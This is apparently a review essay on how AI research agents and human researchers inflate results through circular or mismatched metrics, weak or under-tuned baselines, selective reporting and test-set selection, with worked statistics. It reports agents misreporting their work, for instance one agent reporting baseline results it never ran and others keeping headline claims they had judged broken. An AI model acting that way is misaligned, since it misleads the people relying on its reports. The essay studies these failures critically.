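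The design shows little about newer models, and rerunning it on them would help only a bit. I expect a current model would pass by reporting both metrics when the prompt names both. But the test can't reveal whether an agent recognises a mismatch, because both metrics were valid, and it can't reveal circularity, because the researchers wrote the formulas. It also gives the agent the metrics to choose from, which an open-ended task does not.

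### Metrics that agents choose for themselves

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on newer models. The study ran eight combinations of model and agent software, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, on 100 tasks built from scientific papers in seven fields. Each task described what was known and what remained unresolved, but not the original paper's findings. Seventy tasks were open-ended, and the other thirty came with a score to improve.

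A judge agent running Claude Opus 5 examined the logs, code and report of all 800 runs. It found that 68.1% of the runs used a metric that didn't reflect the research objective, and 69.0% used circular validation or a similar shortcut. Both faults were among the ten most common for every system.

I would be cautious about these rates. The judge had instructions to cover 25 to 40 separate issues per run, which encourages it to find something under every heading. The 68.1% rate equals 545 runs, but only 560 runs had an open-ended task, so the judge either flagged nearly all of those or also flagged many runs in which the task supplied the metric. It agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but that result covers all 45 types of failure together, and agreement on metrics alone could be better or worse.

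A judge may call a metric wrong because it differs from the original paper's. In one run, Sonnet 5 studied the adoption of digital technology by small British firms and reported a gap of 24 percentage points between neighbouring size classes. The judge called this the wrong metric because the original paper's target was a prediction error, but the agent wasn't given that target. GLM-5.2 didn't compute a prediction error on the same task either, so the task description may not have clearly called for one. Some of the 68.1% could be cases where an agent's metric differed from that of a paper it hadn't seen.

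Other cases are harder to excuse. On a question about international trade, Sonnet 5 searched the web and found the original paper, which used a standard index of how specialised a country is in exporting a product. The agent called this "a well-defined, replicable design" but computed China's share of the value added instead. The automated grader gave it full marks because its conclusion pointed in the same direction as the paper's.

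DeepSeek-v4-pro compared two object detectors that scored 0.015 and 0.150 on a scale where a usable detector needs well over 0.5. It reported a 9.8-fold improvement and called the relative comparison "the robust finding". The ratio is correct, but the question was presumably about how well the detectors find objects, and neither was good enough to use.

Switching metrics mid-run seems much rarer. Fei and colleagues describe most misdirected runs as wrong from the start, and their main example of a later change is ambiguous. In that example, Qwen3.7-max simulated archives processed by people and by AI, and the result contradicted its hypothesis. It then called the metric flawed because it "trivially rewards AI-only", as the AI was 8.5 times as fast as people. The objection is reasonable, but the agent raised it only after seeing the result. It wrote a second simulation with a new metric, but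 the simulation ran too slowly, and the agent ended the run with nothing to deliver.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better in this respect on the alarm question from Kirgis and colleagues because it registered its hypotheses. An agent that registers a hypothesis without naming the metric can still switch metrics, but readers can at least compare the hypothesis with the paper.

### Results that could not have come out otherwise

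An agent with a circular metric has no need to switch to another, because the results are favourable from the start. A mild case is the word lists in the personas project, which David Africa criticised as potentially circular. The agent's own reviewer also asked how a fixed list could "measure verbosity rather than topic". Independent human ratings of the outputs would have been a better test, because they could have been unfavourable.

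Some of the simulations that Fei and colleagues describe couldn't have failed. Sonnet 5 asked whether cooperatives include more small farmers than private buyers do. It built a model with 400 farmers and set payment reliability to 0.9 for cooperatives and 0.72 for private buyers, and contract stability to 0.75 and 0.35. It then ran 60 simulations and tested the difference statistically. The test was sound, but it could only confirm the numbers the agent had entered.

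DeepSeek-v4-pro adjusted six parameters until its model reproduced the known decomposition temperatures of four chemical compounds to about 0.1 degrees, then presented the match as evidence for a mechanism. A close match is unsurprising with six adjustable parameters and only four targets. Predicting the temperature of a fifth compound would have tested the mechanism.

A simulation can be informative rather than circular when its result depends on interactions that nobody can work out from the inputs, or when the result holds across a wide range of plausible settings. The farmer model would have been more useful if the agent had looked for the settings at which cooperatives stop doing better.

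Stronger models also make this mistake, sometimes knowingly. Opus 4.8 estimated how strongly a simulated chemical system favours one of two mirror-image products. It reported an energy difference of 2.0 kilocalories per mole, against exactly 0.0 in a control. In its review, the agent noted that the control had to give zero because both mirror-image forms used identical sets of positions, which made the contrast "partly circular". It also noted that individual energies varied by about 9 kilocalories, but it still kept the contrast as its headline result.

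### Fixed metrics and early criticism

Having humans choose the metric prevents most of these problems, but nobody may notice if they choose badly. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that improved a retrieval system. It could change the training settings but not the evaluation, and it never questioned the metric. Reporting several metrics, explaining why each one mattered to users and having a person check the work between runs all helped, but only partly.

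Another option is to criticise the metric before the agent runs anything. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol picked their own questions about problems in society. Fujimura instructed them to revise or discard any question whose main result follows from definitions or from how the data are produced. He added this check because such circularity was the most frequent main complaint in reviews of 13 earlier development runs, so it was evidently still common with models from late 2026.

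Each agent also sent its five best questions to a critic, GPT-6 Astra, before starting the main experiments. In all five evaluation runs, the criticism changed how the agent compared or measured things. The agents were free to reject any point, so they presumably saw some merit in the ones they accepted. But models can be too willing to accept criticism, and there were no runs without a critic to show whether the new measures were better. Still, the timing is a clear advantage, because an agent that changes its metric at this stage hasn't seen the results or written a paper that it would have to rewrite.

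## Choosing baselines and how hard to tune them

An agent with good data and a sensible metric can still make its method look better than it is by comparing it with a weak baseline. A baseline can be weak in five ways.

A baseline may be missing, because the agent compared its method only with variants of itself or left out the simple method that a specialist would have tried first. It may be outdated, because stronger methods have appeared since. It may be badly reimplemented, because the agent wrote its own version of a rival method and a bug makes it worse than the original. It may be under-tuned, because the agent tried few settings for it and many for its own method. Finally, the agent may give the baseline less compute or data than it gives its own method.

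*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of weak baselines from company announcements. Anthropic compared Claude 3 with an outdated baseline, GPT-4, when the more powerful GPT-4 Turbo was already available. Google took a majority vote over 32 of Gemini's answers to each maths question and compared the result with a GPT-4 Turbo score obtained without voting, so the baseline used less compute. Leech and colleagues think researchers could plausibly under-tune a rival by accident, but not choose a weak one by accident. That seems too strict, since choosing a strong rival can take a lot of expertise.

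### What unequal tuning does to a comparison

Suppose that two methods are equally good, in the sense that their scores across reasonable settings follow the same normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. A researcher tries *n* settings for a method and reports the best score. If the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* scores fall below a given value is the chance for one score, raised to the power *n*. The expected best score is then

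$$\mu + \sigma e_n, \qquad e_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{n-1}\, dz$$

where *φ* is the standard normal density and *Φ*(*z*) is the probability of a value below *z*. A single try gives *e*<sub>1</sub> = 0, two tries give 1/√π ≈ 0.56, and numerical integration gives about 1.87 for 20 tries. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of 20 settings therefore beats a single try by 1.87 points on average, although neither method is better.

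If method *A* gets 20 tries and method *B* gets one, there are 21 scores from the same distribution, each equally likely to be the highest. *A* has 20 of them, so its chance of coming out ahead is 20 in 21. The table gives the values for other budgets when *B* gets one try and the standard deviation is one point.

| Settings tried for *A* | Expected lead of *A* (points) | Chance that *A* scores higher |
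|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 95% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 98% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% |

In general, the expected difference between two equally good methods is

$$E[\Delta] = \sigma\,(e_{b_A} - e_{b_B})$$

which is zero when the budgets are equal. This holds for any distribution of scores that the two methods share, not just the normal one. Equal budgets don't remove luck, though. Two best-of-20 scores will still differ, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, but the difference no longer favours either side.

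Even modest tuning of the baseline greatly reduces the expected lead over it. If *A* gets 20 tries, giving the baseline *B* five tries instead of one cuts *A*'s expected lead from 1.87 points to 0.70, and giving it ten cuts the lead to 0.33. With only one try, even a baseline that is truly a point better will usually lose, by 0.87 points on average.

These numbers indicate the rough size of the problem, but they aren't suitable for subtracting from a published result. Real searches aren't random draws. A default that the rival method's inventors recommend is probably better than the average setting, which shrinks the gap, while a researcher who learns from each trial does better than random search, which widens it. Scores also tend to have a ceiling that many settings nearly reach, so the gains may level off sooner than in the table. Part of the spread may also be luck. Rerunning a single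 setting and keeping the best score can produce a gain, but it disappears on fresh data, whereas a better setting stays better.

The calculation also assumes that both methods respond equally to tuning. If *A* and *B* have the same average score, but *A*'s scores have a standard deviation of two points and *B*'s one, then *A*'s best score in 20 trials will be 1.87 points higher than *B*'s on average. Whether this is unfair depends on how many trials the user can run. Someone who can run 20 can expect a better result from *A*, but someone who can run only one has no reason to prefer it.

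### Neural networks against numerical solvers

One of the clearest cases of weak baselines in human research comes from work on solving the equations that describe how fluids move. Standard solvers typically divide space into a grid and compute an approximate solution. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many papers train a neural network to produce the solution faster.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two rules for comparing a machine-learning solver fairly with a standard one. The two solvers must have equal accuracy or equal runtime, and the standard solver must be efficient for the equation in question.

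The first rule is easy to break, though it may sound obvious. Researchers need a very accurate solver to generate training data for the network, and they then time the network against that same solver. The network is less accurate, but the standard solver can also give a less accurate answer quickly if it runs on a coarser grid. As McGreivy and Hakim point out, a comparison that ignores accuracy could show a solver to be orders of magnitude faster than itself. This is a form of under-tuning, because nobody adjusted the solver's grid spacing.

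To find out how often this happens, the two researchers went through publications by people in the area and followed citations to two key papers. Of the 358 candidates they found, 82 compared the speed or compute use of a neural network with that of a standard solver on a fluid-related equation, and 76 of those reported that the network did better. The researchers checked the main claim of each of the 76, giving it the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. They judged 14 comparisons fair and 2 doubtful. The other 60, the weak comparisons mentioned earlier, broke at least one rule. Of these, 25 broke the rule about efficient solvers, and 35 broke the rule about equal accuracy or runtime.

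They also reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine cases, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the one in the paper, and in seven it beat the neural network. One network went from 24 times faster than its baseline to 10 times slower. Another was still faster, but by a factor of 7 instead of 1,000.

McGreivy and Hakim concentrated on highly cited papers about fairly simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. They were also specialists who could pick the best solver for each equation, which many users couldn't do. The difficulty of picking a solver helps to explain the weak baselines. According to McGreivy and Hakim, even people with years of experience find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest on a given equation, and machine learning researchers often lack that experience. Some of the 60 comparisons were therefore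 probably honest mistakes. Papers with fair baselines tended to claim smaller improvements, so a very large speed-up is a reason to check the baseline.

Ellington and colleagues list findings from other fields similar to those on fluid equations. In one re-evaluation of recommendation systems, simpler methods could often beat six of the seven neural approaches that the researchers managed to reproduce. In long-term forecasting, one-layer linear models beat much more complicated networks across nine datasets.

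### Optimizers for language models

Under-tuning is easier to isolate in research on optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights at each training step. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. A series of papers have proposed replacements with claimed training speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, but few developers have adopted them.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten of the challengers against AdamW. Many of the earlier papers had used an AdamW baseline with settings from the published GPT-3 recipe. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed without being better than a properly tuned AdamW.

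Wen and colleagues then tuned every optimizer the same way. They started from settings close to those in the optimizer's original paper and varied one hyperparameter at a time over a fixed grid, holding the others at their best values so far. They kept a new value only if it lowered the validation loss (the model's prediction error on held-out text) by more than 0.003, and they repeated the process until no change met that threshold. In one example, two rounds of changes lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263 before tuning stopped.

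Doing this for every model would have taken too much compute, so they ran the full search only on smaller models, at six combinations of model size and amount of data. For six more combinations, they tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. For the largest models, with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted good settings from formulas fitted to the earlier results.

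With this tuning, no challenger was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the three that Wen and colleagues tested were only about 1.1 times as fast. Even that may overstate the practical benefit, because they mainly counted how much text each optimizer needed to reach a given loss, and some of the challengers take up to 10% longer per step. Of the published claims, the closest to their measurements was the 1.4 times speed-up in the paper that introduced Soap, one of the challengers. That paper was also one of the few in which AdamW had been tuned separately.

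An agent that uses the same settings for both methods may compare them unfairly, because different methods need different settings. The best value for weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for the AdamW optimizer, so any shared value would put at least one of them at a disadvantage. Stopping training early to save compute is also risky, because the ranking of two optimizers can change near the end.

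The finding that the speed-ups shrink as models grow is less secure than the finding about weak baselines. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings with a full search only for AdamW, where the loss was within 0.003 of the best they could find. If the formulas used to predict the settings worked less well for the challengers, then the challengers were under-tuned relative to AdamW at that size. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) lends some support to this explanation, since it attributes consistent gains from the same family of optimizers to the way hyperparameters carry over between model sizes.

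### How agents treat baselines

Agents seem to make many of the same mistakes. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Codex (with GPT-5.4), Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code (with K2.5) write 117 computer science papers on 13 topics. All three agents tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when they mentioned newer ones in their papers. They had been instructed to read the newest work first, so they evidently knew about better rivals in at least some cases. Perhaps the older methods were easier to get running on the single graphics processor available. The researchers don't report how often the agents chose older baselines, so it is hard to compare them with people.

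Agents also drop baselines they planned to run. In 23.9% of the papers, the experiments didn't match the agent's own plan or the paper it wrote, for example because the code left out a planned baseline or ablation. Kimi Code sometimes reported results for baselines it had never run. This is worse than leaving them out, because a reader can't notice the gap.

The study of 100 research tasks by Fei and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common baseline problems are. To build their list of failures, experts read complete runs without a checklist, wrote down what had gone wrong and grouped their notes into 45 types. Three experts then labelled 50 runs independently and refined the definitions over five rounds, until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85. (On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.)

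A second pass then matched each problem in the judge agent's write-up of a run to one of the 45 types or to none, counting each type at most once per run. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.75, against 0.53 for a model that saw only the transcript. But as with the metric failures, the counts are probably too high. For instance, when an automatic checker rejected a write-up as too thin, the judge had to list at least five more problems than before.

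The relevant problem type covers both missing strong baselines and missing ablations. Fei and colleagues count 374 of the 800 runs (46.8%) as clear cases, and the judge raised the problem with reservations in another 163. Each model had 100 runs, and clear cases ranged from 36 for GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3 to 64 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Opus 4.8 had 47 and the smaller Sonnet 5 had 46, so a stronger model didn't obviously help.

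The 46.8% figure includes some runs that lacked only an ablation, so it isn't the share of runs with a missing baseline. Fei and colleagues treat this group of failures as harder to judge. One of their two detailed examples doesn't involve baselines: the agent had six sub-problems to solve and spent its remaining time improving one on which it was already ahead, while another lowered its average. The figure also leaves out some weak baselines, which appear under other failure types. Some tasks, such as one on lymphatic vessels in bone, may have had no rival method to compare with. Among runs that did compare methods, the rate of baseline failures could therefore be higher or lower than 46.8%.

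One agent tested whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a deep network. Its simple model beat an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, by 22.4%. But the LSTM had an R² of 0.076, barely better than always predicting the average, and the agent itself noted that values above 0.6 are typical. In the review it added to its report, the agent wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". It also asked for a naive forecast that repeats the last value. Retraining the LSTM would have taken little compute, and adding the naive forecast would have taken one line of code. The agent did neither and still opened its abstract with the 22.4% figure.

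MiniMax-M3 made a similar comparison and reported an error of 5.95% for a set of decision trees, against 48.79% for an LSTM. It concluded that deep sequence models weren't necessary. But it had given the trees past values of the quantity being forecast and withheld them from the LSTM. A comment in its code reads "the lag/rolling go to the shallow model only". Its own analysis later showed that the value from one hour earlier was the most useful input.

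In both runs, the agent argued for the simpler method, and the weak baseline was the neural network. This is the reverse of what happened in the fluid papers, so requiring every paper to include a simple baseline wouldn't have helped.

Gemini 3.5 Flash tried 15 configurations of its own controller and kept the best, without a comparable search for the baseline. It also allowed its own controller three times the baseline's peak gain. By the earlier formula, the best of 15 tries beats a single try by about 1.74 standard deviations on average, but these 15 configurations were so alike that the standard deviation may have been small.

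Finding a serious flaw and leaving it in place was the most common failure in the study, occurring in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%). The instructions for the open-ended tasks may partly explain this. They required the agent to finish by adding a review that names the paper's weakest point and the evidence that would change the verdict, but included no step for fixing the problem. An agent could follow them exactly and still count as a failure. Each run also had a four-hour limit, and Fei and colleagues didn't report how much time the agents had left.

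That doesn't excuse the abstract about the LSTM, because the agent was told in the same instructions to hedge its conclusion if the evidence was weak. But it suggests that agents would repair more baselines if someone demanded it early enough. In the personas project, a separate reviewer criticised drafts with days left, and the agent ran the matched comparison that reversed its main claim.

### How much tuning is enough

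A critic can always object that a baseline needed more tuning, because no search covers every possible setting. If that objection were enough to dismiss a result, no one could ever show that one method beats another.

The reply is sound about unlimited tuning, but it doesn't justify unequal tuning. A baseline also doesn't need a nearly unlimited search, because the returns fall quickly. In the table above, going from one try to five adds 1.16 points, while going from 20 to 100 adds only 0.64.

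Ellington and colleagues saw something similar when they gave Claude Opus 5 more time to build baselines for nine scientific tasks. A single attempt with a 30-minute limit on running time closed an average of 88% of the gap between a trivial guess and the published deep learning score. Raising the limit to 150 minutes didn't change the average, and five hours of repeated improvement raised it to 96%. With only nine tasks, that gain could easily be chance, and the agents in the longer runs could also read more of the published scores.

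How much tuning the baseline needs also depends on the size of the claimed improvement. Suppose scores vary by one point across settings, and the agent tried 20 settings for its own method and five for the baseline. Unequal tuning would explain a lead of about 0.7 points. If the new method leads by four points, a few more trials for the baseline are unlikely to change the conclusion. If it leads by half a point, the comparison doesn't yet show that the new method is better.

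An agent could also use the stopping rule of Wen and colleagues and keep tuning the baseline, one setting at a time, until a full round of changes improves it by less than, say, a tenth of the claimed lead. This gives the agent a reason to stop that doesn't depend on which method is ahead. However, tuning settings separately can miss two changes that help only in combination.

Researchers who give both methods equal tuning budgets must also choose whether to measure them in trials or compute. Equal numbers of trials give ten times the compute to a method whose trials each take ten times as long, while equal compute may leave a slow method with too few trials to find decent settings. A method with ten hyperparameters also needs a wider search than one with two. Leech and colleagues say researchers should tune both methods a "similar amount" but admit that putting this into practice is "fraught".

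Most comparisons don't need a perfect unit for measuring tuning effort. If the claim is about efficiency, it makes sense to match total compute, including the compute spent on tuning. Otherwise, giving each method the same number of trials over sensible ranges is usually enough, provided that both get the same data and inputs. If matching compute and matching trials produce different winners, the agent should report both results.

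The tuning budget for a new method should include every version that the agent ran and abandoned. An agent that rewrites its method 15 times, then tries five settings each for the method and the baseline, has not given them equal budgets. This kind of tuning is easy to overlook because it feels like inventing the method rather than adjusting it.

An established method can need fewer tuning trials if other people have spent years tuning it and its default settings come from very similar problems. But few methods have had as much attention as AdamW, and an inherited learning rate still made it up to twice as slow as it could have been on a small model. The defaults are a good place to start the search, but their authors may have chosen them for a different problem.

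If the agent has to reimplement a baseline, it should first try to reproduce a published score. A result far below that score usually means a bug or a difference in the evaluation, and more tuning won't fix either. If the agent can't find the cause, it can report the published score next to its own.

Equal tuning also protects new methods. If the baseline comes with excellent settings and the agent tries its own idea only once, the expected gap is just as large but favors the baseline.

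Even when both sides are carefully tuned, a ranking is settled only for the conditions tested. Wen and colleagues and Semenov and colleagues compared many of the same optimizers at about the same time. Muon was one of the best performers in the Wen study, but Semenov and colleagues ranked two others above it. Wen and colleagues think most of the disagreement comes from batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Their batches contained at least 400,000 tokens (pieces of words), while the most thoroughly tuned experiments in the other study used 100,000 or fewer. Both rankings may well be right for their own batch sizes.

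Sometimes an agent lacks the resources to test a baseline under the same conditions as its own system, or the competing system is a commercial one whose workings are secret. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) handles this by labelling each comparison as one of two kinds. Matched baselines run under the same conditions as the new system and support direct claims about which is better. "Contextual references", such as official leaderboard results or a coding agent built on a different model, only give the reader a sense of how good the scores are.

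An agent may also not know which rival method is strongest. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that authors explain in a separate paragraph how they chose their baselines, ask a specialist if they are unsure, and admit any remaining doubt. An agent often has no specialist to ask, but it can run two or three plausible rivals and compare its method with the best of them. That might have exposed many of the inefficient solvers in the fluid studies.

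## Choosing which results to report

An agent that compares its method with two or three others on several datasets has to decide which results go into the paper. Selective reporting means making that decision after seeing the results. Some omissions are harmless, since readers don't need to know about every run that crashed. A useful check is whether the agent would also have dropped the result if it had been good. For example, if half the labels in a dataset are wrong, the agent should drop the dataset whether or not its method did best on it.

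P-hacking is the best-known kind of selective reporting. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers in many fields call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A researcher who p-hacks tries one analysis after another until the p-value drops below 0.05, then reports only that analysis.

The same distortion can occur when the researcher runs only one test. Suppose an agent looks through some outputs, notices that its method seems to do well on long documents, and tests it only on long documents. If the method had seemed to do well on short documents, the agent would have tested it on those instead. The p-value does not account for the tests that the agent would have run on different data, so it overstates the evidence. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the "garden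 of forking paths", and *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) applies the phrase to AI agents. The problem can arise even when each choice is reasonable and the researcher does not intend to cheat.

### One false win in thirty comparisons

Suppose that a new method is no better than either of two baselines, and that an agent compares it with both of them on five datasets using three metrics. That makes 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 comparisons. If each one has an independent 5% chance of producing a false win, the chance of at least one is

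$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

and the average number of false wins is 1.5. So about four times in five, the agent could write a paper about a significant improvement on some dataset, by some metric, over some baseline. Every number in the paper would be correct.

Real comparisons are correlated. Predictions that happen to score well on accuracy usually score well on F1 too, and a lucky draw of test examples can help the new method against both baselines. If the three metrics always agreed, there would in effect be only 10 comparisons, and the chance of a false win would be 40%. If the baselines always agreed as well, there would be five, and the chance would be 23%. The table shows the chance of a false win when all 30 comparisons are equally correlated, assuming normally distributed test statistics.

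| Correlation between comparisons | Chance of at least one false win | Average number of false wins, when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 3.8 |
| 1 | 5% | 30 |

Correlation makes the agent less likely to find any false wins, but the average number of false wins stays at 1.5, so an agent that finds one will probably find several. Three metrics computed from the same predictions are much weaker evidence than three separate experiments, but a reader may take several wins as a sign that the result is robust.

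The 5% figure also applies only if the agent tests for significance. If it counts any higher score as a win, a method will beat an equally good one about half the time, and an agent that makes 30 independent comparisons is almost certain to find at least one win.

The simplest remedy is to report all 30 results. A reader who sees two wins out of 30 can tell that luck would produce about as many. If the agent singles out one comparison, it can divide the significance threshold by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction), here requiring a p-value below 0.0017. The correction is valid however the comparisons are correlated, although it is stricter than necessary when they are closely related. It works only if the agent counts every comparison it might have reported.

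### Selecting experiments by their test scores

An agent can also select results before it starts writing. Both systems in the symbol-sorting study have an internal step that picks the most promising of several experiments, and Luo and colleagues tested whether this step relies on test scores. It should use validation scores instead, because the test data are for the final assessment and selecting on them can inflate the winner's reported test score.

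The researchers had the systems carry out 20 research projects and took five candidate experiments from each, chosen so that they ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then made a second version of each set in which they reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else, so the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score.

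They ran the selection step ten times on each version of each project, which gave 200 choices for each system on each version. A system that ignores test scores should choose about the same candidates in both versions.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed scores |
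|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

With the original scores, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate, but it chose that candidate 49% of the time when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory shifted the same way, but less, and still most often picked the candidate that did best on training and validation data. The difference may arise because The AI Scientist v2 looks at all the candidates together, so the highest test score stands out, while Agent Laboratory rates each one separately from 0 to 1.

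The 200 choices come from only 20 projects, so they are less informative than 200 independent choices, but the shift for The AI Scientist v2 is too large for that to matter. How often the fault would change a paper is less clear. Validation and test scores normally agree fairly well, and a candidate that is worst on one and best on the other probably has a bug. A careful researcher would have investigated such a candidate before choosing or rejecting it.

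The exaggeration also depends on the size of the test set. Suppose five candidates each have a true accuracy of 75%. With 10,000 test examples, as in this experiment, the best of the five test scores would be about half a point too high on average. With 100 examples, it would be about 5 points too high. Selecting by test score therefore exaggerates results most in the small, quick experiments that agents tend to prefer. Developers of these systems could fix the problem by hiding test scores from the selection step.

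### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Companies have done something similar with their own models. Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, and the leaderboard has attracted a lot of attention from the press and the industry.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased model variants on the site and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs in that period.

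To see how much luck was involved, they submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had been serious candidates for release. Those scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in a published response. It correctly pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, but that doesn't make selection harmless, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Each copy had a margin of roughly 20 points in either direction. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would score a little over 20 points too high on average.

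Arena estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. More votes per model reduce noise, so this is compatible with the larger figure for scores based on fewer votes. The size of the gain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is less reliable. Singh and colleagues give it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Both numbers come from simulations and depend on how much the variants were assumed to differ. Several of the researchers also work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, while Arena was defending its own product.

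Arena's better argument is that the boost from luck fades as people cast new votes after the release. It also promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. But new votes don't remove the whole advantage, because if one of the 27 variants really is better at pleasing Arena's voters, it will keep its lead. Arena sees this kind of testing as helping companies find their best model, while Singh and colleagues see a risk that companies will tune their models to the site. Both can be right, depending on how well the votes reflect what other users need.

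A paper by an AI agent normally has no equivalent of the new votes. The agent picks the winner by its score on a fixed test set and publishes that score, so any luck in it goes uncorrected until someone repeats the experiment.

### Agents with assigned beliefs

A researcher's expectations can influence both which analyses they try and which one they report. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* describes an attempt to separate these effects. The researchers took four questions on which human experts disagree: how immigration affects support for welfare programmes, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they used one public dataset and wrote short descriptions of two scientists with opposite beliefs.

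The researchers gave each agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code) one of the descriptions and told it to analyse the data rigorously. They never told it to reach a particular conclusion. The agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, with access to all its earlier results, and then picked one of the 100 results as its main finding. With 20 agents for each belief, this gave 160 final reports.

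The agents' findings tended to match their assigned beliefs on all four questions. For the immigration question, the researchers compared the agents with the 42 human teams mentioned earlier, which had used the same survey data. The teams had estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of a country's population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of teams that favoured immigration and teams that opposed it differed by 2.8 percentage points. For the agents, the difference was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap.

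The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real connection between the figures and people's attitudes. The agents still disagreed by 0.8 points in the expected direction.

The researchers measured the effect of exploration by comparing the average result in the first round with the average in the tenth. The two groups of agents began with almost the same results, which diverged as the agents decided what to try next. In one case, two agents with opposite beliefs found nearly the same weak negative association. The agent that opposed immigration took it as evidence of harm, while the one that favoured immigration suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate and planned to control for them. Adding such controls is legitimate, but the agent might not have planned to do so if the first estimate had been positive.

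The choice of immigration measure shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Analyses based on the number of immigrants already living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those based on recent arrivals more often gave positive ones. Agents that favoured immigration had about twice the odds of measuring it by recent arrivals.

The effect of selection is the difference between the average result in the tenth round and the result the agent reported. On all four questions, selection widened the gap between the two groups, and exploration and selection both contributed substantially to that gap. Telling agents to report a typical result from their search would therefore remove only part of the bias.

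#### What reviewers could see

Most of the final reports passed review. An AI reviewer based on a different model, GPT-5.4, found no major error in 137 of the 160 (86%). People with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields then judged a sample of 40, with three reviewers for each report, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%). The average reviewer passed 69%. The reviewers often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.30 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Before the AI review, another AI agent had checked the reports for statistical errors and repaired some of them, so the 86% is probably higher than it would have been for the agents' original work.

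But better reviewers wouldn't have solved the problem, because the reviewers saw a summary of only one of the 100 analyses, and a sound analysis doesn't show that the agent chose it for its result.

The study used social and biomedical data, so it's unclear how well its numbers apply to machine learning. An analyst with a fixed survey can't run a new experiment, so the results depend heavily on which controls the analyst includes. A machine learning agent usually can, but its choices of dataset, metric and baseline can play the same role as controls. The researchers suggest extending their approach to these choices but didn't test this. They also told each agent to run 100 varied analyses, so the study doesn't show how much agents would search without that instruction.

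### Do newer models still do this?

The effect of assigned beliefs seems to depend on the set-up and the model. Bertran and colleagues ran almost 5,000 analyses with four older models on three datasets. Telling the agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but telling it to look for supporting evidence made a large one. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with a prompt that openly encouraged p-hacking than with the most sceptical prompt. These agents didn't have to run 100 analyses each, which may have given their assigned beliefs less chance to affect the results.

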